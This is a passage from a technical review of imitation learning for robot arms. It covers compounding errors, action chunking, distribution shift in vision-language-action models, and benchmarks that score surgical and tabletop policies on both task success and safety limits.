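In 2010 Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell had concluded, more optimistically, that the damage grows no faster than the square of the task's length. They treated each command as either right or wrong. If the copy goes wrong with probability ε at each step, and a wrong command can spoil at most all H steps of the run, the expected number of spoiled steps is at most H²ε. For 100 steps and one wrong command in 100,000, that bound is 0.1 steps.

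This works for chess moves or words, where a copy can match the expert exactly. But robot commands are continuous, so a policy that is 0.01 mm off every time always counts as wrong, which makes ε equal to 1 and the bound useless. Simchowitz and colleagues give a simple example where the average error falls in proportion to 1/n with n examples, while the chance of an exact match stays at zero. Rounding commands to a grid would make exact matches possible again, but the rounding errors can then compound.

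### Policies that escape the bound

The result for stable systems covers smooth policies that use only the current state and whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state. The construction fails if any of these conditions is dropped. For example, suppose the system multiplies a deviation by either 1.05 or −1.05 at each step, with the sign unknown. A policy that alternately pushes by −1.05 and +1.05 times the deviation removes it within two steps, because one of the two pushes must cancel it.

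Choosing between the pushes at random usually works too, because each push has an even chance of removing the deviation permanently. This suggests a reason why diffusion policies, whose randomness can depend on the state, may do better than smooth ones. But there is about a one in a thousand chance that the first ten pushes are all wrong, which makes the deviation nearly 1,700 times its original size. Because of such rare cases, the average deviation still grows by 5% per step.

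Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated their difficult stable system. With ordinary imitation learning, the error while the policy ran rose during training even as the error on held-out demonstrations fell. A diffusion policy did better, and executing its commands in chunks of four or eight improved it further. Random commands, which do not interfere with the system's own stability, kept the deviation smaller than any learned policy did, though they accomplish nothing else.

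### Showing the policy how to recover

Better data can remove the ambiguity. In the example above, a few demonstrations with p away from zero would be enough to identify which system the learner faces. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain imitation is enough if the demonstrations smoothly cover the neighbourhood of the path and the expert keeps the system stable. The error in operation then grows at most in proportion to the number of steps. Skilled experts do not naturally supply such data, because they seldom stray far enough from the path to need to recover.

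DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell published in 2011, collects the missing examples in repeated rounds. In each round, the developers train the policy and let it run, the expert gives the correct command for each state the policy reached, and the developers add these answers to the training data. Because the policy makes mistakes during these runs, developers of surgical robots have to run it on a simulator or a phantom. The expert also has to judge individual commands without feeling the robot respond, which is harder than steering it.

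Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, argue that a single round of data collection can be enough. In their method, the expert steers as usual while software adds random noise to the commands before they reach the robot. The noise pushes the robot off the path, and the recording includes the expert's corrections.

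The training data must contain the command the expert intended, without the noise. Some demonstrations must also be free of noise, because the noisy runs drift away from the normal path and a policy trained only on them learns that path less well. Zhang and colleagues prove that, with an even mix of noisy and noise-free demonstrations, the squared error over a run is at most proportional to the run's length times the training error, even if the robot on its own is unstable.

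In Zhang and colleagues' simulations of a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, noise injection performed about as well as DAgger. Performance collapsed when they trained on the noisy commands instead of the intended ones. The theorem assumes that the robot's response changes smoothly, which is doubtful when a gripper touches a part. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that random noise may also be unsuitable for highly dexterous work. It would not be acceptable in a needle driver inside a patient.

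### Why action chunks help

Executing actions in chunks, with no new observation until the chunk ends, can keep errors from growing and requires no new data. If the arm is open-loop stable, an existing deviation shrinks during each chunk, and only the policy's reaction to the next observation can enlarge it. Suppose the deviation shrinks by 10% per step and the reaction can triple what remains. If the policy observes at every step, the deviation can grow by a factor of 2.7 each cycle. With 11-step chunks, the factor is at most 0.94, so the deviation dies out.

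Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which the error stays within a constant multiple of the training error however long the run lasts. They also assume that the policy would be stable if the robot moved as the policy predicts, even if the robot's actual motion is slightly different. The robot has to execute the chunks, because the guarantee does not hold if the policy predicts a long chunk and the robot uses only the first command.

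A controller that pulls the end effector towards a commanded position can provide open-loop stability, because it brings the tip back if something pushes it aside. But it does not reposition a part that has slipped in the gripper or repair torn tissue. On HalfCheetah, which lacks such a controller, chunking made performance much worse.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation. It compares chunks with delayed policies, which issue one command at a time, each based on an image from several steps earlier. The table shows each method's success rates in simulation at its best chunk length or delay.

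| Benchmark | One command per image | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 varied tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Libero-10 | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Tool Hang (precise insertion) | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

Lazzati and colleagues point out that a delayed policy acts on an older image, which shows the robot before its latest errors accumulated and so looks more like the training data. A delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary one, so making fewer decisions cannot explain most of the gain. Human habits also matter. In one task, the demonstrators paused for several steps at a drawer handle before pulling, and a policy given only the current image has no information about how long the robot has already waited.

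On Tool Hang, a fixed delay recovers only half of the gain, while picking the delay at random at each step recovers nearly all of it. Lazzati and colleagues attribute this to an averaging effect, as if the robot were switching among several slightly different policies. Training several separate networks and combining them raised the success rate on Tool Hang to 87.6%. On a real Franka arm, with 50 demonstrations and 50 trials per method on each of three tasks, random delays did at least as well as chunks, and both clearly beat the ordinary policy.

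### Measuring the growth directly

Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested whether twelve simulated manipulation tasks have the stability that the chunking theorem needs. He altered one command by about as much as a trained policy typically errs, let the robot execute the following commands unchanged, and measured the gap to an undisturbed run over 24 steps. He called a state stable if the gap shrank fast enough to halve over those steps, and unstable if it grew fast enough to double. Either trend also had to be statistically clear.

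In every task, at most 5.5% of the states were stable. Between 3% and 31% were unstable, and the rest showed no clear trend. The median a in the recursion above was between 1.006 and 1.026. Over the first eight steps, 40% to 85% of states counted as unstable, because the gap usually opened quickly and then levelled off. Extrapolating the early rate to 100 steps would therefore greatly exaggerate the final error. Some of the early growth may be the arm catching up with the altered command.

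These results are hard to explain if open-loop stability is the main reason that chunks work. Goyal found that only 1.4% of states in the Tool Hang demonstrations were stable and 31% were unstable, yet chunks nearly tripled the success rate on that task in experiments by Lazzati and colleagues. The two studies used different policies, so the comparison is loose, but it favours the explanation based on older images and averaging. The theorem may still be a good guide to where chunks will fail, as they did on HalfCheetah.

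Having the policy observe more often did not solve the problem either. When it chose a new command at every step after the disturbance, the gap often no longer clearly grew, but it seldom shrank. Only 3 to 88 states per task were clearly stable in this condition, while hundreds were not. Goyal concludes that developers should train recovery explicitly, which supports the use of noise injection and expert corrections. The paper is a single-author preprint based entirely on simulation, so its findings need confirmation on physical robots.

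### The price of acting without looking

On the Franka arm, Lazzati and colleagues executed commands in chunks of 10 at 15 commands per second, so the policy ran for two-thirds of a second without using new images. A tool tip moving at 50 mm per second covers 33 mm in that time. If a vessel slips out of the jaws just after a chunk begins, the robot still completes the planned motion unless a separate guard detects the change.

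Zhang and colleagues expect little further benefit once chunks pass the length needed for stability, which favors keeping them short. The useful length depends on time as well as the number of commands. Lazzati and colleagues found that delayed policies no longer performed as well as chunks at 50 to 60 commands per second. Treating every five commands as one unit helped considerably, perhaps because people correct their movements only a few times a second.

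Random delays avoid the long blind period. With delays of zero to nine steps at 15 commands per second, the image behind each command is 0.3 seconds old on average, and sometimes almost current. But the policy must compute a command every 67 milliseconds, which rules out models as slow as the 321-millisecond one mentioned earlier.

Another option is to average overlapping chunks, which is called temporal ensembling. The designer sets the weights by hand, as in *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (2026). In tests by Lazzati and colleagues, equal weights scored only 42.2% on Tool Hang, well below ordinary chunks. Large jumps between chunks remain a separate danger.

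A robot could also shorten its chunks in states where errors grow fastest. Goyal trained a network to recognise these states from camera images and joint readings. The network's scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It is unclear how much shorter chunks would help, because looking again rarely made the errors shrink.

### From a worst case to an actual arm

A worst-case theorem proves that a bad system exists, but it doesn't prove that a welding arm or a needle driver is one. The figure of 1.05 per step comes from the theorem's construction and doesn't describe any particular robot. The harsher result for unstable systems, as stated, covers a 100-step run only if at least 43 numbers describe the state. A seven-joint arm has 14, an angle and a speed for each joint, although loose objects and soft tissue add many more.

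The proof also depends on the learner not knowing the system's equations of motion. If it knew them, it could consider only policies that keep the system stable. Engineers know these equations fairly well for an arm in free space but much less well for contact, where something like the two-systems trap could plausibly occur. Soft and stiff tissue may look the same in every demonstration if the surgeon never pressed hard enough to reveal the difference, yet they require different corrections once the instrument presses too deep.

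The form of the command also affects how errors grow. If the policy outputs absolute positions and the arm reaches each one almost immediately, Lazzati and colleagues show that the total error grows roughly with H² rather than exponentially. This resembles the case a = 1 in the first table, where the deviation grows steadily and its sum grows with the square of the run's length. Even with this slower growth, a drift of 10 mm over two seconds is far too much near an artery.

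The positive theorems do not provide usable safety limits either. For smooth systems in general, Lazzati and colleagues prove that chunks of 10 over a run of 100 steps limit error growth to the order of 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion. This is far below 2¹⁰⁰ but still too large for any developer to use in certifying a robot.

The theorem implies that low error on recorded demonstrations cannot by itself establish that a real arm will behave safely in operation, and the simulated trials of Yee and colleagues also suggested this. None of these studies measured *a* on a physical arm. A developer could do so on a phantom or with dummy parts by nudging the tip 1 mm off its path and recording whether the gap to an undisturbed run closes. The developer would have to repeat the test at many points of the task, especially during contact, because a policy that recovers well in free space may still push the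 wrong way once the arm touches something.

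## What happens when the scene differs from the training data?

A policy can end up in an unfamiliar situation without having made any error, for example when someone bumps the camera, the patient starts to bleed, or a technician fits a new gripper. Researchers call a difference between the training data and the situations met in use a distribution shift. Such a shift can also increase the errors that build up over time. In the recursion above, if a shift raises the fresh error per command from 0.1 to 1 mm, the limit of the accumulated error for a self-correcting policy (a = 0.95) rises from 2 to 20 mm.

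### How a change reaches the policy

A change can alter the policy's input, the effect of its commands, or both.

| Change | Policy's input | Effect of its commands |
|---|---|---|
| Camera moved | The whole image from that camera shifts | Same, unless commands are relative to the camera |
| Lighting | Brightness, colours and shadows change | Same |
| Background | Irrelevant parts of the image change | Same |
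| Object moved | The object appears elsewhere | The old movement now misses it |
| Stiffer tissue | Almost the same until contact | The same movement presses harder |
| Bleeding | Colours change and landmarks disappear | Wet tissue may slip |
| Worn tool | Barely visible change | The grip slips or closes in the wrong place |
| Calibration drift | Same images, sometimes a wrong arm position | The arm moves in the wrong direction or too far |

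If a camera looking straight down at a table from one metre above it tilts by 5 degrees, the centre of its image moves about 87 mm across the table. A policy that has learned to link places in the image with arm positions may then reach that far to one side. The tilt doesn't affect the view from a camera on the robot's wrist. Moving the robot's base has a different effect, as *Towards Pose-Robust Few-Shot Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains. The arm shifts within the fixed camera's image while the scene stays put, the wrist camera's view changes, and the arm's reported position and commands now refer to the new base position.

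Calibration errors affect the arm's movements rather than the images. If the software that converts image directions into arm directions is off by 10 degrees, a 50 mm movement ends about 9 mm to the side of its target. The policy can correct this after the next image, but not in the middle of an action chunk.

Stiffness matters only when the arm touches something. Suppose the tissue in the demonstrations resists with 0.2 newtons per millimetre, so pressing 3 mm deep takes 0.6 newtons. On scarred tissue five times as stiff, the same movement applies 3 newtons, even if the two tissues look identical.

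### Seven changes in simulation

LIBERO is a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, such as putting a bowl on a plate. The best VLAs complete more than 95% of them under the conditions they trained on. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed one aspect of the tasks at a time and tested ten models, some of them variants of the same network. The table shows the ten models' average drop in success rate, in percentage points, and the drops that *ΔWAM* (2026) reports for two newer models.

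| What changed | Average of ten models | π0.5 | X-VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position, angle or distance | 62 | 22 | 75 |
| Arm's starting posture | 60 | 19 | 8 |
| Image noise and blur | 40 | 7 | 35 |
| Object layout | 30 | 11 | 26 |
| Lighting | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 11 | 22 |
| Background textures | 23 | 2 | 2 |

Fei and colleagues call the changes modest, which fits only the smaller ones, such as a camera turned by 2 degrees. Their range also includes cameras at twice the original distance and cameras moved tens of degrees around the scene. Success rates fall considerably as the changes become more severe. *Leap-VLA* (2026) reports 80% success at the easiest of the benchmark's five difficulty levels and 53% at the hardest.

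The order of the rows does not hold for every model either. A model in *RoboSeed* (2026) follows the usual pattern, with about 95% success under new lighting, 66% under new camera views and 61% from new starting postures. Leap-VLA's model handles new camera views better than new lighting, with 77% success compared with 54%. Developers therefore can't assume that a change that looks small to a person will have little effect on a particular policy.

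Comparing scores from different papers requires some caution. For π0, the predecessor of π0.5, ΔWAM lists both the published overall score of 54% and a score of 69% from a rerun. About half of the gap comes from the camera tests, where the score rose from 14% to 61%, and about a third comes from the tests with new starting postures, where it rose from 6% to 41%.

Changes in an operating room or factory rarely happen one at a time. Fei and colleagues tested one model, OpenVLA-OFT, under pairs of changes, with 2,000 trials per combination. If the effects were independent, two changes that each preserve 80% of normal success would together preserve 64%. The model's success rates were consistently lower than independent effects would produce.

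### Inputs that made little difference

Rewording the instruction did limited harm, partly because some models hardly used it. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT an empty instruction, its success at picking up particular objects barely changed, and only long, multi-step tasks clearly suffered. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success dropped almost to zero because the models tended to repeat the original task. On a production line, a robot like this would keep picking the usual part after the order had changed.

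Adding unfamiliar objects to the table reduced performance only slightly for five of the ten models, but moving the target reduced it much more. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised positions instead of learning to recognise the target.

When the images from every camera were black, success fell close to zero. When only the fixed camera's image was black, three models still completed between 43% and 67% of the tasks using the wrist camera. The wrist camera's close-up view also helps when the fixed camera is changed. Under those changes, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 60% of trials, compared with 17% for a version without a wrist camera.

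### Faults that no camera shows

*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the LIBERO tasks unchanged but altered the robot and its set-up in eleven ways, each at five levels of severity. At the first level, with faults such as a camera twisted by 2 degrees or a base 1 cm out of place, eight models averaged 91% success, close to their normal 93%. Their average fell to 77% at the third level and 51% at the fifth, where the camera was twisted by 25 degrees or the base was 15 cm out of place.

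Four of the faults do not affect the images. The table averages the eight models over all five levels.

| Fault | Range | Success (93% without fault) |
|---|---|---|
| Movements rotated about the vertical | 2–25 degrees | 68% |
| Movements too large or too small | 5–50% | 88% |
| Commands executed at the wrong rate | 5–100 per second instead of 20 | 63% |
| Noise in the hand position reported to the policy | 2–50 mm | 92% |

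The last row shows that OpenVLA-OFT also ignored the reported hand position. Its success stayed at 97% on one group of tasks even when that position was completely false, apparently because the policy located the arm in the image. Similar noise in the controller's own measurements makes the arm move wrongly, and at 2 cm it cut success from 96% to 47%. A policy that ignores the reported position isn't affected by errors in it, but it also can't use the joint sensors to detect a misleading image.

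X-VLA kept a 97% success rate when its movements were rotated. It outputs the position the gripper should reach, and Cui and colleagues suggest that the controller can keep correcting towards that target, whereas errors in relative movements add up. The advantage would probably disappear if a calibration fault displaced the target. A 2-degree rotation would shift a target 500 mm from the base by about 17 mm. X-VLA was among the worst models when the fixed camera was twisted, with a 33% success rate.

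Controllers that rely on a wrist camera can fail when its mount shifts. Twisting or sliding the camera's bracket reduced π0.5's success rate from 97% to 67%, while NORA, which uses only the fixed camera, stayed at 84%. Gripper pads up to 25% too small or too large lowered the average success rate to 84%. Real wear can also make pads smoother, which changing their size does not reproduce. All these results come from one simulated arm with one fault at a time.

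### Following a suture

After each stitch in a long seam, a surgical assistant grasps the trailing thread and pulls it taut. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained policies to do this with the SO-101, a low-cost open-source arm. One operator recorded 160 demonstrations, just under an hour of movement, on a silicone skin pad surrounded by a blue surgical drape. A wrist camera and a side camera supplied the images.

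The researchers compared four policies. ACT (Action Chunking with Transformers) and Diffusion Policy are relatively small networks that learned only from the study's demonstrations. SmolVLA and π0 are vision-language-action models (VLAs) that include an already trained image-and-language network, which the researchers left unchanged. They varied the number of demonstrations, the cameras and the background, for a total of 32 configurations with 20 trials each. A person held the thread still, and a trial counted as a success if the robot got the thread into its gripper.

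For the background test, the researchers removed the drape and exposed the tabletop, instruments and clutter around the pad.

| Policy | Success with drape | Success without drape | Main failure without drape | Wrist camera only | Side camera only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 50% | 10% | Wrong depth (70% of trials) | 20% | 40% |
| Diffusion Policy | 65% | 10% | No coherent attempt (90%) | 40% | 20% |
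| SmolVLA | 65% | 40% | Wrong depth (55%) | 40% | 10% |
| π0 | 75% | 50% | Wrong depth (40%) | 45% | 15% |

With the drape in place, the policies misjudged depth in 20% to 35% of trials, stopping short of the thread or going past it. ACT missed sideways just as often. Removing the drape nearly tripled ACT's depth errors, which suggests that it had used the drape to judge distance. Diffusion Policy stopped making sensible attempts, and the arm stayed still, wandered off or repeated the same motion. The two VLAs still reached for the thread but misjudged its depth more often.

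With 20 trials per condition, chance could explain π0's fall from 15 successes to 10 and SmolVLA's from 13 to 8, but it is unlikely to explain ACT's fall from 10 to 2 or Diffusion Policy's from 13 to 2.

Wang and colleagues retrained the policies for each camera arrangement, so only the background test measures the effect of a change made after training. The camera tests show what each view contributes. Depth errors rose to between 40% and 65% of trials without the side camera, and the robot missed sideways in 30% to 45% without the wrist camera.

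π0 reached 65% with only 64 demonstrations and then stayed between 65% and 75%, while the other three policies mostly improved with more demonstrations. With more data, Diffusion Policy stopped making incoherent attempts, but every policy still made depth errors. The images probably contain too little information about the distance to a thin thread, and more demonstrations from the same cameras can't add it.

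π0 also worked alongside a surgeon who was sewing the silicone pad. It handled 23 of 25 stitches, but only three of the five rounds of five stitches went through without a failure. The surgeon could nudge the thread by a few millimetres to help, so the 92% is not comparable with the 75% in the table. In both failed rounds, the gripper came in so far off target that the surgeon had to let go of an instrument to correct it.

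### Real arms and real tissue

Wang and colleagues attribute the VLAs' robustness to their earlier training on large datasets, but a test on a real industrial arm, the UR5e, makes that explanation harder to generalise. In *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction*, Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) trained policies on 120 demonstrations to grasp a phantom bowel at the point a surgeon indicated and pull it taut. In familiar conditions, ACT completed 10 of 20 attempts, while SmolVLA and π0.5 completed none. SmolVLA made erratic and dangerous movements against the tissue. Both VLAs received zeros in place of the arm's position, which may have hurt their performance.

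The best policy was a version of ACT with separate output networks for each phase of the task. It completed 17 of 20 attempts on the phantom and, without further training, 12 of 15 on pig bowel ex vivo. Mazza and colleagues report that it performed better than plain ACT with new grasp sites, dim light and phantom fat covering part of the view. They ran only five trials per change, which could reveal a very large drop in success but is too few to distinguish a 60% success rate from 80%.

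Other physical tests were smaller or less relevant to surgery. *Robust-WAM* (2026) reports that changing the light above a Franka arm from white to purple or cyan lowered an existing model's success rate on three tabletop tasks from 80% to 57%. *Juno* (2026) reports 15 successes in 20 trials on a PiPER arm with a new background, and 14 in 20 when the working height also changed. In surgery, *Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that subtle, deliberate changes to the camera image cut subtask success by 61% on average in 620 physical trials on phantoms.

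### Remedies and their measured gains

Developers can record demonstrations under many conditions or generate the variety in simulation. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 simulated runs with varied scenes. Its success rate rose from 56% to 93% under camera changes, but only from 22% to 30% with new starting postures. Overall, it rose from 68% to 80%. *ZimaBlue* (2026) reports a similar gain under camera changes for a newer model, from 58% to 95%, and a gain of about 5 points overall. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit of the method, because the training runs contained the same kinds of variation as the test.

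Cui and colleagues retested the improved model from Fei and colleagues on the faults in LIBERO-RIG. It did better than the original when the fixed camera moved (79% against 59%) or twisted (87% against 70%). On calibration errors, wrong command rates and the other faults unrelated to the fixed camera, the two models were within 2 points of each other, since training on varied images does not teach a policy to correct an arm that moves in the wrong direction.

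Changing what a network learns to predict can help it handle unfamiliar scenes without more varied demonstrations. ΔWAM trains a model to predict future video along with the robot's movements, and gives extra weight to the parts of the scene that respond to the robot's actions. The model scored 88% on LIBERO-Plus, compared with 52% for the model it builds on. Robust-WAM's training method raised success under coloured lights from 57% to 80%, almost the same as under white light.

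Surgical researchers can seldom collect varied demonstrations on patients, but recordings of operations are plentiful. In *SurgVIL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimated the instruments' movements from such videos and added them to demonstrations on phantoms. They tested the policies on a da Vinci research robot, using pig liver, chicken breast with fake blood, and gallbladders with the duct and artery in unusual positions. The videos substantially improved performance on real tissue. But the estimated instrument positions were off by 6 to 10 mm on average, so the videos are better suited to teaching what tissue looks like than how to move precisely. In training, the video data had half the weight of the phantom data.

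None of this addresses stiffness, which neither LIBERO-Plus nor LIBERO-RIG varies. Wang and colleagues note that silicone does not reproduce the mechanics needed to test tension on a thread. Force sensing addresses stiffness directly, because a controller that stops at 1 newton would press 5 mm into the soft tissue in the earlier example but only 1 mm into the stiff tissue, without having to identify either. The sensor has to be near the tip, because one outside the body also picks up friction in the trocar. Feeding the force reading to the policy as another input gives weaker protection, since the policy may not use it, just as several models did not use the arm's reported position.

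Fine-tuning on site means recording new demonstrations with the actual cameras, lamps and parts, then continuing the training. In the suture study, demonstrations lasted about 20 seconds each, so the 64 that brought π0 to 65% took little more than 20 minutes of movement, plus the time to reset the scene. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026) describes a more laborious process. To get a VLA to place a bag of accessories in the space left in a package, the team refined the hardware, the software, the way the robot executed commands, and the collection of training data.

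A policy tuned to one set-up can fail when someone moves the camera. If the arm's calibration drifts, recalibrating it is usually simpler than retraining the policy. A technician can have the arm touch a few points at known positions before each shift and recalibrate if it misses them.

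## Does completing the task mean moving safely?

Nearly all the experiments in the previous section reported a success rate, the share of runs that end with the task done. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, which surveys how researchers score surgical robots, classifies this as an outcome metric, which ignores how the robot performed the task. A gripper that sets a bowl on its plate gets the same score even if it knocks over a glass on the way.

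Failures hide just as much. SmolVLA's dangerous movements against the phantom bowel earned the same zero that a harmless miss would have earned.

### Scoring the path as well as the result

Judging each run separately for safety shows whether a robot that completed its task also moved safely. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 24 policies on two existing sets of simulated tasks, the LIBERO tabletop tasks and the RoboCasa-365 kitchen tasks, without changing the tasks or the definitions of success. The researchers recorded forces, torques and object positions during each run, and afterwards checked the recording against eight limits.

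| What the check covers | Limit |
|---|---|
| Force between the arm and the furniture | 200 N |
| Force between the held object and the furniture | 200 N |
| Highest force in any recorded contact | 200 N |
| Movement of an object that is not part of the task | 5 mm |
| Tilt of the held object while the robot carries it | 15 degrees |
| Downward slip of the held object in the gripper | 2 cm |
| Torque at any joint | 87 N·m |
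| Contact of the arm with itself | None allowed |

Each limit applies only to tasks that permit it. Sliding a wine bottle into a rack requires tilting the bottle, so the tilt check is off for that task. The 200 N figure comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work near people. The simulated scenes contain no people, so Fan and colleagues use the figure as a stand-in and don't claim that a robot within their limits is safe in any certified sense.

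For each limit, the software computes a margin, which is the limit minus the highest value in the run. A run is safe if none of its margins is negative. To compare violations of different limits, the software divides each overshoot by the difference between the limit and a "severe" level, and caps the result at 1. The severe level is twice the limit for force, displacement, tilt and torque. With a force limit of 200 N, a contact of 201 N scores 0.005, one of 300 N scores 0.5, and one of 400 N or more scores 1.

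Out of 100 π0.5 runs on the tabletop tasks, about 75 succeed within all the limits, 21 succeed but break at least one, 2 fail safely and 1 fails unsafely. About 22 runs therefore break a limit, but a success-rate table would count 21 of them as successes and show only about 3 failures.

The other policies look similar. In the table below, "safe success" means the robot completed the task and stayed within every applicable limit. Each policy had 800 runs.

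| Policy (tabletop tasks) | Success | Safe success | Share of successes that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2 | 97.9% | 80.4% | 18% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.8% | 79.7% | 19% |
| VLA-Adapter | 97.6% | 80.6% | 17% |
| VLANeXt | 97.6% | 80.5% | 18% |
| X-VLA | 97.2% | 80.1% | 18% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 97.1% | 77.1% | 21% |
| RIPT-VLA | 97.1% | 77.1% | 21% |
| SimVLA | 96.9% | 78.7% | 19% |
| π0.5 | 96.6% | 75.2% | 22% |
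| InternVLA-M1 | 96.4% | 79.6% | 17% |
| Cosmos-Policy | 95.2% | 73.7% | 23% |
| UniVLA | 94.8% | 77.7% | 18% |
| GR00T-N1.7 | 94.2% | 70.2% | 25% |
| π0 | 93.9% | 74.7% | 20% |
| π-RL-130 | 93.0% | 73.0% | 22% |
| π0-FAST | 86.6% | 71.6% | 17% |
| SmolVLA | 73.2% | 61.3% | 16% |
| OpenVLA | 69.4% | 58.6% | 16% |

Fifteen policies complete more than 90% of the tasks, but none completes more than 81% safely. The kitchen tasks are harder, and the gap between completing tasks and completing them safely is wider there. Each policy had 900 runs.

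| Policy (kitchen tasks) | Success | Safe success | Share of successes that broke a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 81.9% | 44.2% | 46% |
| WorldDreamer | 68.3% | 37.2% | 46% |
| PRTS | 64.1% | 33.7% | 47% |
| RLDX-1 | 58.4% | 34.4% | 41% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 53.6% | 29.0% | 46% |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 47.2% | 20.9% | 56% |
| GigaWorld-Policy | 43.1% | 23.1% | 46% |
| π0.5 | 42.3% | 22.5% | 47% |
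| π0 | 32.4% | 20.1% | 38% |

Task success is a partial guide to safety. Xiaomi's model has the most successes and the most safe successes, and across both sets of tasks, 58% of failed runs broke a limit, compared with 22% of successful ones. But the better policies in this table mostly finish more often, and their successes are no safer. Among the five policies that Fan and colleagues tested together, success rates ranged from 43% to 82%, while the unsafe share of successes stayed between 45% and 48%.

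### How bad were the violations?

Some of the limits are strict. Nudging a salt shaker by 6 mm counts as a violation, though few people would mind it in a kitchen. About 40% of the unsafe successes on the tabletop reached the severe level or involved the arm touching itself, compared with about 18% in the kitchen, but a push of only 10 mm can count as severe. The absolute rates therefore depend heavily on where the limits are set, but the ranking of the policies changed little when Fan and colleagues made the limits moderately tighter or looser.

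Some tasks may be hard to do within the limits. In the task of moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run of every policy broke a limit. On three other tasks, even the policy that broke limits least often did so in more than half of its successful runs. Fan and colleagues can't tell from these figures whether the violations are unavoidable or whether all the policies share the same fault.

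On at least one group of tasks, many violations were avoidable. Fan and colleagues paired safe and unsafe runs by π0.5 that had begun from the same situation and had both succeeded, then trained the policy to prefer the safe one. Training on 607 pairs raised the share of runs within all the limits from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three rounds of training with different random seeds. Success fell slightly, from 99.5% to 98.7%. A success score could not have been used to choose between the runs in each pair, because both had succeeded.

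The violations also differ in how long they last, which matters for anyone supposed to step in. Runs that exceeded a force limit typically did so for a single control step on the tabletop and for no more than a fifth of a second in the kitchen, and there was little sign of the force rising gradually beforehand. Displaced or tilted objects typically stayed that way for dozens of steps. A person watching could probably straighten a tilted cup but couldn't react in time to stop a blow.

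The simulated forces are somewhat unreliable. The simulator computes contact once per step, so it smooths out short, sharp impacts, and part of the remaining peak is an artefact of the software. To check the results on real hardware, Fan and colleagues filmed a small SO-101 arm and scored two of the eight kinds of violation from the video. Of 26 successful runs, 4 were unsafe. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with the simulations.

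### How hard the instrument pulls

A force limit of 200 N, about the weight of a 20-kilogram mass, is too high to be useful inside a patient. In *Force-Aware Autonomous Robotic Surgery* (Abdelaal, Fang and colleagues, 2025), an expert gently lifting a flap of artificial tissue applied an average force of 0.14 N.

The task was retraction, in which the robot grasps a flap of tissue and lifts it to expose what is underneath. Surgeons often use a third robot arm for this, but they can steer only two at a time, so they have to keep switching between arms. Abdelaal and colleagues recorded 60 demonstrations on the da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK), a research platform built from da Vinci hardware. They trained two versions of ACT, the relatively small network from the suture study. Both received camera images and joint angles, and one also received the forces and torques measured by a sensor mounted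 under the tissue.

The experiment used two silicone samples that looked the same, but one was nearly three times as stiff as the other. All the demonstrations used the softer one. Each policy had 50 attempts on each sample. An attempt counted as a success only if the robot grasped and lifted the flap, kept hold of it and did not damage it.

| Tissue | Force as input? | Success | Mean force, all runs | Mean force, successful runs | Highest force |
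|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, as in training | Yes | 76% | 0.29 N | 0.26 N | 6.65 N |
| Soft, as in training | No | 26% | 0.47 N | 0.28 N | 7.08 N |
| Stiff, new | Yes | 70% | 0.40 N | 0.39 N | 7.62 N |
| Stiff, new | No | 20% | 0.84 N | 0.42 N | 8.68 N |

Force sensing roughly tripled the success rate, and it helped as much on the unfamiliar tissue as on the familiar one. Abdelaal and colleagues suggest that the policy without force sensing had trouble detecting when it had touched the tissue. That policy either closed its jaws on air or pushed until the tissue visibly deformed.

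The force-aware policy used less force on average, mostly because it had far fewer failed attempts. Over all runs, its average force was 38% lower on the soft tissue and 52% lower on the stiff one. (The paper's abstract gives "62% less" and "an order of magnitude", which its own measurements do not support.) Among successful runs, the two policies pulled almost equally hard. The statistical test behind the force comparison, though not the success rates, also has a problem: it seems to have treated tens of thousands of force readings as independent, when they came from only 100 runs per tissue.

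The last column matters most for a patient. In all four rows, the highest force occurred during a run that counted as a success. The silicone survived, but a peak of 7 or 8 N is about 50 times the expert's average, and living tissue may tear under a force that only stretches silicone. Force sensing improved the policy's timing but did not limit how hard it pulled, so the controller would have to impose that limit.

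In an operation, the sensor could not sit under the tissue. Abdelaal and colleagues propose using newer robots with built-in force feedback, such as the da Vinci 5, or estimating the force from images and the robot's own measurements. Either method might be less accurate than their laboratory sensor.

### SRT-H and the eight gallbladders

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a 100% success rate as its main result. A da Vinci research robot clipped and cut the duct and the artery of eight pig gallbladders ex vivo without a person taking over. None of the gallbladders had appeared in the training data.

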